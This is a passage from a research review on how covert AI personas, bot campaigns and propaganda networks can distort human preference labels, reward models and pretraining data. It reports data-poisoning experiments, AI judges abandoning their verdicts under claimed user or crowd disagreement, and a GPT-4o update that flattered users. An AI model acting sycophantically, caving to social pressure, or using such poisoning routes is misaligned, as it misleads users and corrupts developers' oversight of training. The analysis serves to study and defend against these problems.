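That would require an experiment that randomly assigned people to a covert AI majority and then measured their private preferences. None of the studies here did this, perhaps because it is hard to justify without participants' consent. Lee and Lee mention that researchers tried to test persuasion with undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView forum, but withdrew the study after a public backlash.

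### Evidence from real platforms

The field evidence is less alarming than the laboratory evidence. The Russian Twitter operation of 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions, but few users saw much of it, so this is weak evidence about people who see a great deal of such material. The operation also concerned a presidential election, on which many people already had firm views. Opinions on a local issue, such as a small town's road scheme, are probably easier to change.

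The Reddit experiment by Oda and colleagues tested symbolic awards, a milder social signal than a crowd. Between April 2025 and January 2026, they gave users an award from an account that either looked human or called itself a bot. The message with it praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or said the user had won a lottery. A control group received nothing. Across 2,442 observations, awards did not make users more active over the next 12 hours. People who received a lottery award from the bot wrote less than the control group. Votes for users' later posts increased after moral praise from the human-looking account, but this result was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

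Oda and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment, split into nine conditions, may have been too small to detect weak effects. Its results still count against the idea that every fake social signal changes behaviour. They have little bearing on synthetic consensus, because users received an award from one stranger rather than agreement from many people, and the study measured activity and writing style instead of opinions. Users were significantly more likely to message the human-looking account back than the bot, which suggests caution about applying experiments with labelled AI to covert accounts.

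In October 2023, the British government held a public consultation that included plans to restrict disposable vapes. The University of Bath's *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026) announced a short paper in *Tobacco Control* in which Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore examined the responses. The health department had identified 90,835 of the 118,756 responses (76%) as coming from bots. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the paper, *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026), all but two of these answered only three questions, and more than 99.9% of those opposed the restrictions. Black (2026), in *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?*, quotes a newspaper report that 79.6% of the valid responses supported the plans. If the department had counted every response, support would have been below 20%.

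A simple script could have ticked the same boxes 90,000 times, and none of the flagged responses contained free text, so the senders need not have been the AI bots that news reports described. Maani and Gilmore could not verify the department's classification or identify who was responsible. In preference-data terms, the flagged responses were fabricated labels. There is no sign that they changed any real person's mind, and the department excluded them from its decision. If an operation had instead persuaded thousands of real people to oppose the restrictions, no bot detector could have removed their responses.

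People are aware of fake accounts and may even suspect too many of them. A 2023 study from Indiana University found that participants overestimated how common social bots were and how well they could recognize them. They also thought they were harder for bots to influence than other people were. The Ukrainian outlet Texty describes the study in *Чому люди бачать ботів там, де їх немає* ("Why people see bots where there are none", 2026).

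Fake agreement should persuade people less if they are generally suspicious of online accounts. In the earlier calculation about the street closure, a 1% chance that one operator ran all ten accounts removed most of the weight their agreement carried as evidence. But people may suspect the wrong accounts. Texty quotes DiResta on a popular story that Ukrainian strikes on data centres had silenced Russian bots. DiResta said the story was comforting partly because it supported the belief that one's political opponents are not real. A person who dismisses real opponents as bots, and trusts any account that passes a quick inspection, could become more vulnerable to fake agreement on their own side.

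### How large an effect on preferences is plausible

Song and colleagues' figure of 0.7 standard deviations for labelled AI is probably too high. An experiment with 30 people in each group has a good chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about that large, and significant results from small samples tend to exaggerate the effect. Lee and Lee's estimates on questions of value were close to zero, but with wide margins of error. Both experiments are compatible with a true effect of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations. If opinions on the street closure followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would raise support from 40% to between 48% and 52%.

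Covert AI could influence people more than AI they know about, since they would have less reason to discount it. Franzen and Mader's confederates moved political opinions by perhaps 19 percentage points, but their participants answered immediately, in a group that appeared to agree. A social media feed usually contains some disagreement, and a rater may not judge a model's replies until hours or days after seeing it. Those differences should make the effect on raters smaller.

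For an unfamiliar question of value, a shift of around ten points among people who saw the feed therefore seems a reasonable working assumption, though this figure is a judgment rather than a measurement. The evidence is also compatible with no effect, which is more likely where people already have firm opinions. A much larger shift would be surprising outside a laboratory.

None of these studies showed participants fake agreement and then asked them to choose between two AI replies, so the size of the effect on preference data is a guess based on other kinds of judgment. It might be smaller than the effect on opinions, because raters also care about whether a reply is clear, accurate and well written. When two replies are equally good in these respects, as in the street example, a small change of opinion could reverse the choice of a rater who was nearly undecided.

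A developer could test fairly cheaply whether a feed of AI personas changes raters' choices. The study would recruit raters who agreed to some deception and randomly assign half of them to see the feed before comparing replies. An 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in the share choosing reply A would require about 385 raters in each half, and detecting a rise to 45% would require about 1,530. Even the smaller number is larger than any single group in the experiments described here. To measure how much of the change lasted, researchers could remove the feed and have the same raters judge the replies again a few weeks later, before explaining the deception.

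## How influenced judgments become a reward model

A developer who collects labels for the street comparison sees which reply each rater chose, but not what the rater had read that week. Outside influence can also reach the data in ways other than a feed of AI personas. The rating page can display something that sways the choice, and developers also train on votes and ratings from people who never signed up as raters.

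### Routes into preference data

The raters in the street example had seen the feed before they started work. Some evidence suggests that the attitudes people bring to a labelling job affect their labels, even when the task has right answers. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), annotators checked an AI's labels for tables of emissions. Those who liked AI less were more accurate, because they left fewer of its mistakes uncorrected. The study did not assign these attitudes at random, so something else about these annotators could explain the difference.

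Cues on the rating page can strongly affect which labels annotators choose. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers tag quotes from community conversations with themes such as vaccine hesitancy. Five people tagged each quote, and some first saw tags suggested by an AI model. On the main dataset, annotators working unaided reached a majority for 40% of the tags that GPT-4 would have suggested. Annotators who saw the suggestions reached a majority for 81% to 87%. Labelling the suggestions as AI made little difference. All five annotators chose a suggested tag 8% of the time without help and 38% of the time when the page had already highlighted it.

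Some suggestions may have been good ones that people would otherwise have missed. But researchers often treat agreement among annotators as a sign of reliable labels, and here agreement rose because everyone had seen the same suggestions. A page that displayed other people's votes would also be closer to social proof than one AI's advice is, and the best evidence on the effect of displayed votes is still Muchnik and colleagues' experiment with fake upvotes.

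Ordinary users also supply labels. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o that April used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT as an additional reward signal. The updated model flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. The company believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding this behaviour in check. As far as is known, nobody had manipulated these users, but the episode shows that everyday ratings can change a model's behaviour through training. The small group of users who tried the update before launch had also liked it, so a check based on user preferences missed the problem.

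Developers have also converted public votes into preference data for years. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) did this with upvotes on Reddit and on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. In *WorldPM* (2025), Wang, Lin and colleagues built about 15 million pairs of Stack Exchange answers to the same question, labelling the answer with more net votes as preferred. Adding a model trained on these pairs to the internal RLHF pipeline of Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, improved results on the team's own evaluations by 4% to 8%. A model that learned only from votes on a mathematics forum did about as well on tests of general human preferences as one that learned from the whole network. If preferences transfer this easily between subjects, distorted votes in one subject might affect answers in others, though Wang and colleagues did not test that.

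A bot's vote on such a site is a fabricated label, and the real votes it attracts are influenced preferences. Stack Exchange makes this influence possible by displaying each answer's running vote total and sorting answers by it, as *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) explains. Evidence on how much voters follow the total is mixed. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) cites studies in which earlier votes strongly influenced later ones. But *The Myopia of Crowds* (2016), which covers five years of activity in 250 Stack Exchange communities, found that following the crowd was not very significant and that an answer's position on the page mattered more. Because position depends on votes, a few early fake votes could still lift an answer to the top of the page, where more people would see it and vote for it.

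The Stanford Human Preferences dataset contains 385,000 labels inferred from Reddit scores. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) explains that the dataset treats a comment as preferred only if it outscored one posted earlier. The preferred comment therefore did not win by having more time to collect votes, but it could still have won because of fake votes.

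### Preferences that people construct while rating

Raters must choose an option even when they have no settled view of the question. Ghafouri and colleagues use older survey research to interpret these choices. Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers, which suggests that they had no opinion to report.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes, where there is no preference behind the answer, from constructed preferences, which carry some information. If a rater chooses A in 75% of settings because different legitimate considerations come to mind each time, training on that as a weak preference for A may be reasonable. It is less reasonable if the choice follows the wording of the question or the order of the replies. Preferences constructed under the influence of the street feed could look stable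 as long as the feed kept running, so screening out inconsistent raters could leave those preferences in the data.

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) tested how much the rating task itself can change people's choices. Participants all learned the same rules and scoring for a delivery game on a grid, so they should have had the same goal when they compared pairs of paths. One group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The second wording moved choices slightly but significantly towards paths that collected more points along the way. A third wording, about which path reflected better decision-making, had no significant effect.

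Each of these groups had only nine people, and they judged paths in a game rather than chatbot replies. A larger experiment with about 40 people in each group found a clearer effect. The page displayed a calculated figure for each path, and people's choices shifted towards that figure even though nobody told them to use it. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues wanted to help raters express a fixed goal more consistently, but someone else could presumably display a different number to steer raters towards a different goal.

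Raters' working conditions might also matter. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesise that prolonged stress changes what raters reward, and that distressed raters may come to favour replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. The evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderators, who view violent material at high volume with little support, and it is not known whether similar strain has changed anyone's preference labels. Their account of how a shift shared by many raters passes through training is more useful here, because it applies whether the cause is stress or a feed of AI personas.

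### Fitting the street example

Without the feed, 40% of raters choose reply A, which recommends closing the street. Suppose the feed adds 1.0 to the log-odds that a rater who has seen it will choose A. The Bradley-Terry model makes the score gap between the replies equal to the log-odds, so the calculation is short:

- Unexposed raters: ln(0.40 / 0.60) = −0.41
- Exposed raters: −0.41 + 1.0 = 0.59, and 1 / (1 + e^(−0.59)) = 64%
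- Half of each: 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 64% = 52%, and ln(0.522 / 0.478) = +0.09

The reward model has no input for what a rater has seen, so it fits the pooled figure. Reply B would have led by 0.41 points, but A now leads by 0.09, even though half of the raters never saw the feed and every rater answered honestly.

This effect moves exposed raters by 24 percentage points, which is more than the evidence suggests. About ten seemed a reasonable working assumption. With a ten-point shift, 45% of all raters would choose A, and B would still lead by 0.20 points instead of 0.41. In the notation of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, the pooled share choosing A is p₀ + fδ, where p₀ is the share who would choose A anyway, f is the fraction of labels that come from exposed raters, and δ is the shift among them. The majority flips when fδ is larger than the distance from p₀ to 50%. A realistic campaign that reached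 half of the raters could therefore reverse the majority on a question where they would otherwise split 46% to 54%, but probably not where they would split 40% to 60%.

The last step of training can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the language model can give only replies A and B, and starts out equally likely to produce either. In the ideal solution to the training problem, the odds of A over B become e^(gap/λ), where λ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. If λ is 0.1, for example, the model would recommend keeping the street open 98% of the time with the uninfluenced gap of −0.41. With the gap of +0.09, it would recommend closing the street 71% of the time, even though only 52% of raters preferred that answer. Real training only approximates this solution, and the result depends heavily on λ.

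### Shared bias and random error

Random mistakes, by contrast, weaken the reward signal but do not change which reply is ahead unless they affect more than half of the labels. Suppose nobody has seen the feed, but one click in ten lands on the wrong reply. A's share rises from 40% to 42%, because B has more supporters to misclick, and the gap shrinks from −0.41 to −0.32. If three clicks in ten were wrong, A would still get only 46%. A larger sample can make up for much of the lost precision.

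Collecting more labels does not correct for the feed's influence, because the feed pushes everyone who sees it in the same direction. With 100 labels from the half-exposed raters, A would have a majority about two times in three. With 1,000 labels, this rises to about nine times in ten, and with 10,000, to practically always. More labels therefore make the developer more confident in an answer that these people would not have given without the feed.

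Real datasets rarely contain thousands of labels for one pair of replies, so a reward model learns mostly from similar pairs. A campaign about a single street would therefore influence few comparisons. A campaign that praised street closures in hundreds of towns, or one side of a national issue, could shift many comparisons in the same direction, and a reward model might learn from them to score that position higher in general.

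This shared bias is different from correlation between raters, which makes the estimate less precise. The pooled share would move by fδ even if exposed raters made their choices independently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate the loss of precision with a standard formula from survey statistics. If raters come in clusters of n people whose answers have a correlation of ρ, dividing the total number of raters by 1 + (n − 1)ρ gives the number of independent raters who would provide the same information. With clusters of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation for RLHF raters. But AI companies often hire them through a few vendors whose workers may live in the same region, so a local campaign could reach most of one vendor's raters and none of another's.

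### Exposure as hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) analyses a more general version of this problem. It defines hidden context as anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the data that the reward model receives. In the paper's example, the hidden context is the income of students who use a chatbot for advice on applying to college. Most of them are well off and prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less, which greatly harms the few who need it.

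In the street example, let z be 1 for a rater who has seen the feed and 0 for one who has not. The value a rater places on a reply can then be written u(reply, z), but the reward model has to give each reply one score that does not depend on z. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the model will rank replies by their Borda count, which is a reply's average probability of beating the alternatives. With only two replies, the one with the higher Borda count is the one the majority chose, which here is A.

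They also prove that the learned ranking still matches the ranking by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every reply, independently for each one. This makes precise the claim that random error averages out. The feed does not meet this condition, because it makes A more attractive and leaves B as it was.

Another of their theorems shows that no method using only comparisons can always recover the ranking by average value, however much data it has, because a comparison records which reply someone prefers but not how strongly. Suppose 52% of raters think closing the street would be slightly nicer, while the other 48% need to drive along it to reach a clinic. Keeping it open may well have the higher average value, but most of the labels will favor closing it.

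Even the true average would include the feed's influence, since half of it would come from people who had seen the feed. To learn what raters would have preferred without the feed, a developer needs their values at z = 0. The developer can't get these from the labels unless somebody recorded who was exposed, because another town where nobody had seen a feed and 52% of raters sincerely preferred A would produce the same proportion of labels for each reply.

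Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest training reward models to predict a range of values for each reply instead of a single score. They tried this on a mix of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, without marking which was which. In one version of the method, the replies explained 53% of the variation in value, compared with 89% and 77% when the model was trained on each kind of label separately. Developers can therefore use the method to detect that something unrecorded is affecting the labels.

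It would be less useful against synthetic consensus. A disagreement between exposed and unexposed raters can look just like an honest disagreement between drivers and pedestrians. If every rater had seen the feed, 64% would choose A, so raters would disagree slightly less than they do in the 60% to 40% split without it.

### Whether raters or quality checks would notice

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested whether raters notice when the recorded preference is not the one they gave. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of AI replies. After four of those comparisons, the next page displayed the reply they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 objected to none.

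In one case, a participant picked a reply explaining that people linked the planet Venus with the devil. The page then showed the other reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate". Psychologists call this choice blindness and have found it before with photographs of faces and moral opinions.

The 91% probably overstates how many people were fooled. In 35% of the swaps, the written reason matched the reply the person had originally chosen, which suggests they remembered it at some level or had not read the new page closely. Only 21% of the reasons clearly drew on the swapped reply, and another 36% were too vague to trace to either. The page also showed only one reply, without an identifying letter, while many rating pages keep both replies in view.

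Wu then examined what wrong labels do to a reward model. He trained models on a public dataset of 160,800 comparisons after swapping a random share of the labels, and tested them on comparisons he had left alone. One model had 86 million parameters and the other had 2 billion. He measured the reward margin, which is the average difference between a model's scores for the preferred and rejected replies, and accuracy, which is how often it scored the preferred reply higher. The margin fell to half its original size when about 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and about 33% for the larger one. Accuracy hardly moved:

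| Labels swapped | Fall in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

The Bradley-Terry model helps explain the difference. In this model, a reply that should win 80% of the time leads by 1.39 points. Randomly swapping 30% of the labels reduces its win rate to 62% and its lead to 0.49 points. Accuracy depends only on which reply is ahead, so the smaller lead does not lower it.

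The weaker signal made the reward models worse at choosing replies. Wu generated 64 replies to each of 200 prompts, had the corrupted models pick the best, and scored their picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half of the labels swapped, the picks were no better than random, even though the corrupted model gave its picks higher scores when it had more replies to choose from. Swapping the labels on the closest 30% of comparisons nearly destroyed the signal in both models, while swapping them on the clearest 30% left it largely intact.

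None of this tests synthetic consensus, because the participants saw no false agreement. Wu instead changed the record of their choices. His swaps were also random, whereas a feed pushes labels in one direction. So a developer can't use his figures of 16% and 33% to judge how many influenced preferences a dataset can tolerate.

Some of his findings do apply here. If people can give fluent reasons for a choice they did not make, then a rater's explanation is weak evidence that their preference was free of outside influence. His results for close comparisons are also relevant, because a feed is most likely to change the choice of someone who was nearly undecided.

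Accuracy is an even worse check on influenced preferences than it was in Wu's experiment. Wu tested his models on labels he had not swapped, but a developer would normally test on held-back labels from the same half-exposed raters. In the street example, this test would favour the influenced model, because a reward model that favoured A would agree with 52% of the test labels, while one that favoured B, as the raters would have done without the feed, would agree with 48%.

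### AI judges in place of raters

Many developers now have AI models compare replies, which is cheaper than paying people. An AI judge also wouldn't have seen the street feed unless it was in the prompt or the training data. That could be an advantage when checking whether an answer is correct, but AI judges respond to social cues too.

Wu ran a version of the swap on fifteen AI models. Each model compared two replies and then received a message that calmly thanked it for preferring the one it had rejected. Nine of the models accepted this no more than 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4% and 33% of the time. In a separate condition, the message correctly identified the model's choice but added that the user thought the other reply was much better and that the model should reconsider. The median model then switched 91% of the time. That figure excludes two models for which a coding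 error had mixed the two conditions.

Some of the models that detected the swap may have done so by referring back to the reasons they had just written. When Wu had the models make their initial choice without giving reasons, four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept the false account. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Six models detected almost every swap with or without written reasons. Most of the fifteen are now at least a generation old, and the pressure came from one user instead of a crowd.

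*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) is more informative because it tested newer models and included an apparent crowd. It compared seven language models with eight typed decision models, which are cheaper judges that return a probability for each option without writing any text. In one test, the prompt claimed that between 60% and 90% of people thought the worse answer was better, and several of the typed decision models sided with this alleged majority. The language models from 2026 were less biased overall, so the problem may be shrinking for developers who can afford the best judges. For the typed decision models, most of the cues tested mainly reversed verdicts they had been unsure of.

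Using several AI judges does not solve the problem if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked small open models to judge deliberately tricky comparisons several times and took the majority verdict. One model was right 46.3% of the time with a single verdict and 48.2% of the time with a majority of five. The correlation between its errors across verdicts was above 0.9. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Like five accounts run by the same operator, five AI judges may therefore provide little more evidence than one.

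Developers also train and check many AI judges against human preference data, so a judge can learn from influenced preferences without receiving the feed that shaped them. On a question like the street closure, the developer wants to know, in part, what the residents prefer. An AI judge can predict that, but only from what people have said or chosen elsewhere, where other feeds may have influenced them.

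## When models and human preferences shape each other

In the street example, training on half-exposed raters produced a model that recommended closing the street 71% of the time. Suppose the operator shuts the feed down. Residents still ask the model about the street, its answers mostly favor closing the street, and some residents change their minds. The developer later trains the next version on these residents' ratings. Removing fabricated labels would not help, because every label comes from a real person.

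The feed's effect can outlast the feed if the model's advice sways people enough. Without any influence, 40% of raters choose reply A (log-odds of −0.41). For simplicity, this example assumes that the model always recommends the reply most raters chose last time and that every rater hears its advice. If the advice shifts the log-odds by 0.3 towards the recommended reply, 47% choose A, and the next version goes back to recommending that the street stay open to cars. If the shift is 0.5, 52% choose A, so the next version and every later one recommend closing the street. In a town that never saw the feed, the same 0.5 shift would favour the other reply, and only 29% would choose A. Two towns with identical residents could therefore end up with opposite majorities because fake residents once appeared in one town's feed.

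The advice has to move raters by at least 0.41, or ten percentage points, to sustain the feedback loop. That is a lot to expect when only some raters will have asked for advice.

The loop can also make opinions look more independent than they are. If ten neighbours repeat what the same model told them, they provide little more evidence than one neighbour would. Their agreement can mislead a resident in the same way synthetic consensus does, though it differs because nobody is pretending to be someone else.

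### The lock-in model

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, ask what happens when such a loop runs for a long time. They are interested in lock-in, a state in which a belief or value has become dominant and is hard to dislodge even with contrary evidence. Their mathematical model has N participants, of whom one is a chatbot and the rest are its users, and it works as follows:

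1. Everyone tries to estimate the same unknown number. In every round, each participant makes a noisy observation of it, independent of everyone else's.
2. Each user forms a private estimate from their own observations. Confidence in it, defined as one divided by the variance, grows by the same amount each round.
3. Each user also hears the chatbot's estimate and averages it with the private one, giving more weight to whichever is more confident. First, though, the user multiplies the chatbot's stated confidence by b, the user's trust in the chatbot. A b of 0 means ignoring it, and a b of 1 means taking it at face value.
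4. The chatbot does the same with the users' estimates, multiplying each user's stated confidence by a. This represents preference learning.
5. Users report their combined estimates, not their private ones. The chatbot therefore learns from opinions it has already influenced, and users hear their own earlier opinions back as if they were new evidence.

The last step counts the same evidence twice, then counts the result twice again. Because the chatbot adds up reports from N − 1 users, each round trip from users to chatbot and back multiplies confidence by (N − 1) × a × b. The threshold for lock-in is

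(N − 1) × a × b = 1

For 101 participants with equal trust in both directions, the results are:

| Trust (a and b) | (N − 1) × a × b | Weight of a belief after one round trip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 | A quarter of what it was |
| 0.1 | 1 | The same |
| 0.2 | 4 | Four times what it was |

With trust of 0.05, the echoes of a belief add only a third to its original weight, and the group's estimate converges on the truth. The estimate also converges exactly at the threshold, though in simulations the group becomes overconfident. With trust of 0.2, five round trips multiply a belief's weight by 1,024 while private evidence keeps growing at a steady rate, so new observations soon have almost no influence. Qiu and colleagues prove that above the threshold the group never converges on the true value.

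The theorem does not give the size of the group's error, which may be small. By the model's equations, 101 participants with trust of 0.2 would typically have an error less than a tenth as large as that of a single observation, because even their earliest estimates draw on 100 users. Errors that users share are more dangerous. The first two rounds of observations supply about three quarters of the weight in the final estimate. If a feed biased everyone during those two rounds and then disappeared, about three quarters of the bias would remain no matter how much unbiased evidence came later. With trust of 0.05, the bias would fade away.

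### How well the assumptions fit

Qiu and colleagues call their condition for lock-in relatively weak, and a chatbot with millions of users seems almost certain to meet it. But they also note that people tend to scale down their trust as a group grows, and a poll of five million may influence someone less than a talk with five friends. If the chatbot averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, a becomes 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and lock-in requires b to be greater than 1, which means users would have to trust the chatbot's estimate more than their own.

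A reward model seems closer to averaging votes, since a 60-40 split produces the same score gap with a hundred votes as with a thousand. That makes lock-in much less likely than the 101-participant example suggests, although some people probably do trust a chatbot more than themselves on unfamiliar questions.

Lock-in also requires users to treat the chatbot as an independent source, which is fairly realistic because they can rarely see whose ratings shaped its answer. But chatbots also learn from things other than their users' opinions, including answers that a program can check, and people sometimes check facts for themselves. Qiu and colleagues list both as forces that work against lock-in and leave open how strong they are.

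The hardest assumption to carry over to preferences is that there is a true value to find. Sometimes there is something like one. For example, the unknown number could represent how much residents would enjoy a car-free street once they had lived with it, and a trial weekend would count as an observation. But if residents disagree about whether quiet matters more than convenience, there may be nothing to observe, and it is unclear what would make an answer false. The model then supports only the weaker conclusion that the group can become more certain without learning anything, and that its final view depends heavily on what people happened to say early on. A further question is how a developer should choose an objective when the system changes what people want.

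### Simulated users and real conversations

Qiu and colleagues tested whether the same thing happens with opinions expressed in words by running a simulation with 100 agents, all played by the small language model GPT-4.1-Nano. The agents held opinions taken from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which drew its view from the group's opinions. After 200 rounds, the agents' opinions on every topic had converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1. On whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg should have retired earlier, opinions were divided at first, with an average near 0.5, and ended up around 0.9.

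The instructions probably contributed to this. They told agents that the authority had expertise, asked them to be keen to update, and forbade them to call the issue complex. An agent that has to take an unambiguous stance can't settle in the middle. The simulation therefore shows that a loop can produce lock-in among agents that update readily, but it is weak evidence of how often lock-in happens among people.

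The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and ChatGPT models over about a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts that users mentioned, arranged them in a tree, and measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be. They focused mainly on concepts related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop narrows people's thinking, diversity should fall over time, and its trend should turn downwards when a new model version trained on more recent human data arrives.

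The diversity of these concepts fell over time among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5-turbo users, and both trends were statistically significant. But the trend turned significantly downwards at all three version changes in the data. The researchers also followed heavy users individually, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six of these analyses pointed towards lower diversity after version changes, but only two were significant, and the main one was not (p = 0.07).

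This evidence is suggestive, and Qiu and colleagues call it early-stage. It covers only three dates, and people may use a new version differently for reasons unrelated to what it learned from earlier users. The measure also tracks which subjects people raise, not what they think about them. A thousand users who all asked about abortion would count as less diverse even if they disagreed completely.

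### Loops that drive models apart

If people with different politics use different models, their feedback could make those models less alike. *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 1,884 Americans in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when accurate answers earned them money.

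Törnberg and colleagues then trained pairs of identical models on simulated feedback. One model in each pair received 90% of its feedback from Democrats and 10% from Republicans, and the other received the reverse. On 160 new survey questions that divide the parties, the paired models gave different answers 12% to 41% of the time, depending on the model family. The researchers deliberately chose a setup that would produce large differences. Every simulated rater preferred the answer most popular in their party, and real audiences are less lopsided. With gentler training, which they tested on two families, the paired models differed on less than 4% of questions.

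In another simulation, with 5,000 users and four models, small initial differences between the models attracted different users, whose feedback then widened those differences. Randomly reassigning the feedback among the models largely stopped this. In a single training test, pooling the feedback also reduced disagreement between two small models, from 31.9% to 3.8% of questions.

With separate loops, residents could come to agree with friends who use the same model and find their disagreements with everyone else puzzling. Pooling would avoid that division but bring everyone closer to the single shared source in the lock-in model. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in writing, where a shared model may make each author easier to understand but reduce variety across authors.

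### When AI edits what people say to each other

AI can also change how much people appear to agree by altering the messages they send each other. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics while preserving the writer's meaning. The models still tended to shift the opinions expressed. One of Google's Gemma models, for example, made posts more favourable to gun control and feminism and less favourable to atheism.

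They then modelled a social network in which people repeatedly average their original opinion with the opinions they see, after the AI has edited them. Let s be the weight people keep on their original opinion. Each edit pulls an opinion towards a point that the AI treats as neutral, and k is the share of the distance from that point that remains afterwards. If everyone uses the tool, is equally stubborn, and gives and receives equal influence, then

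long-run shift = one-off shift × (1 − s) / (s + (1 − s)(1 − k))

Suppose average support for the street closure is 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's neutral point is 0.70, and each edit moves an opinion a tenth of the way toward that point, so k is 0.9. One round of edits raises the average by 0.03. If s is 0.3, the multiplier is 0.7/0.37, or about 1.9, and support eventually rises by nearly 0.06.

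In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of whom used the tool, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. The long-run shift can still be small if the bias is small, and the simulated users accepted every edit. Tsirtsis and colleagues did not test whether real opinions move this way, and LinkedIn has since dropped its post-improvement tool, one of their main examples. The mechanism is still plausible, and removing bots would not affect it, because a rater who reads the edited posts sees real neighbours who appear keener on the closure than they are.

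A platform can also influence the direction of the bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts, and found that the resulting explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. When they removed one guideline telling Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant.

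### Text written for crawlers

Synthetic consensus can enter a model before anyone rates its answers, during pretraining, when the model learns from huge collections of web text. If a hundred fake residents praise a street closure on a hundred pages, the model can learn from them as if they were a hundred separate opinions. If someone later asks what residents think, the model may answer that most support the closure.

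Some propaganda is reaching the archives that developers use. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes in bulk with the help of AI. The archive held 37 pages from the network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. That is a tiny share of the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, and developers filter the archive before training on it. DFRLab got an older Llama model to reproduce a Russian state media article on alleged biolabs almost word for word, but could not get it to reproduce anything from another Russian site with nearly 10,000 archived pages.

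Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that text in public comment sections can survive the usual filters. They then trained small models on data containing planted claims that one company was better than its rival. The highest dose of these claims raised the largest model's preference for the favoured company by 19 percentage points, but less than 3 points remained after ordinary instruction training. Later training may therefore remove much of the influence, though their largest model was far smaller than commercial ones.

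Commercial models provide further evidence. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that these models described China's institutions and leaders more favourably when asked in Chinese than in English. They link this difference to training data from state-controlled media, which have produced coordinated text for longer and in much larger quantities than any bot network.

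Audits differ widely on how often chatbots repeat propaganda. In 2025, NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* tested 416 answers in April 2025 and found that only 5% did so. The chatbots cited the network almost entirely in response to narrow questions that reputable outlets had not covered. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) likewise reports that leading chatbots repeat Kremlin propaganda much less than earlier work suggested. But GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested topics with little or no mainstream coverage and found that two models repeated contested or false claims in about seven in ten answers.

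These results are compatible if the main problem is a lack of other sources. Many chatbots search the web while answering, so an operator may not need to influence their training. In *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) examined 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election and found that AI assistants cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian but 4.0% of those in Latvian. They attribute the gap mainly to how the assistants retrieve sources. Few reputable outlets cover subjects like a small town's road scheme, so posts by fake residents could make up much of what a chatbot finds.

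### Whether approval rewards claims of agreement

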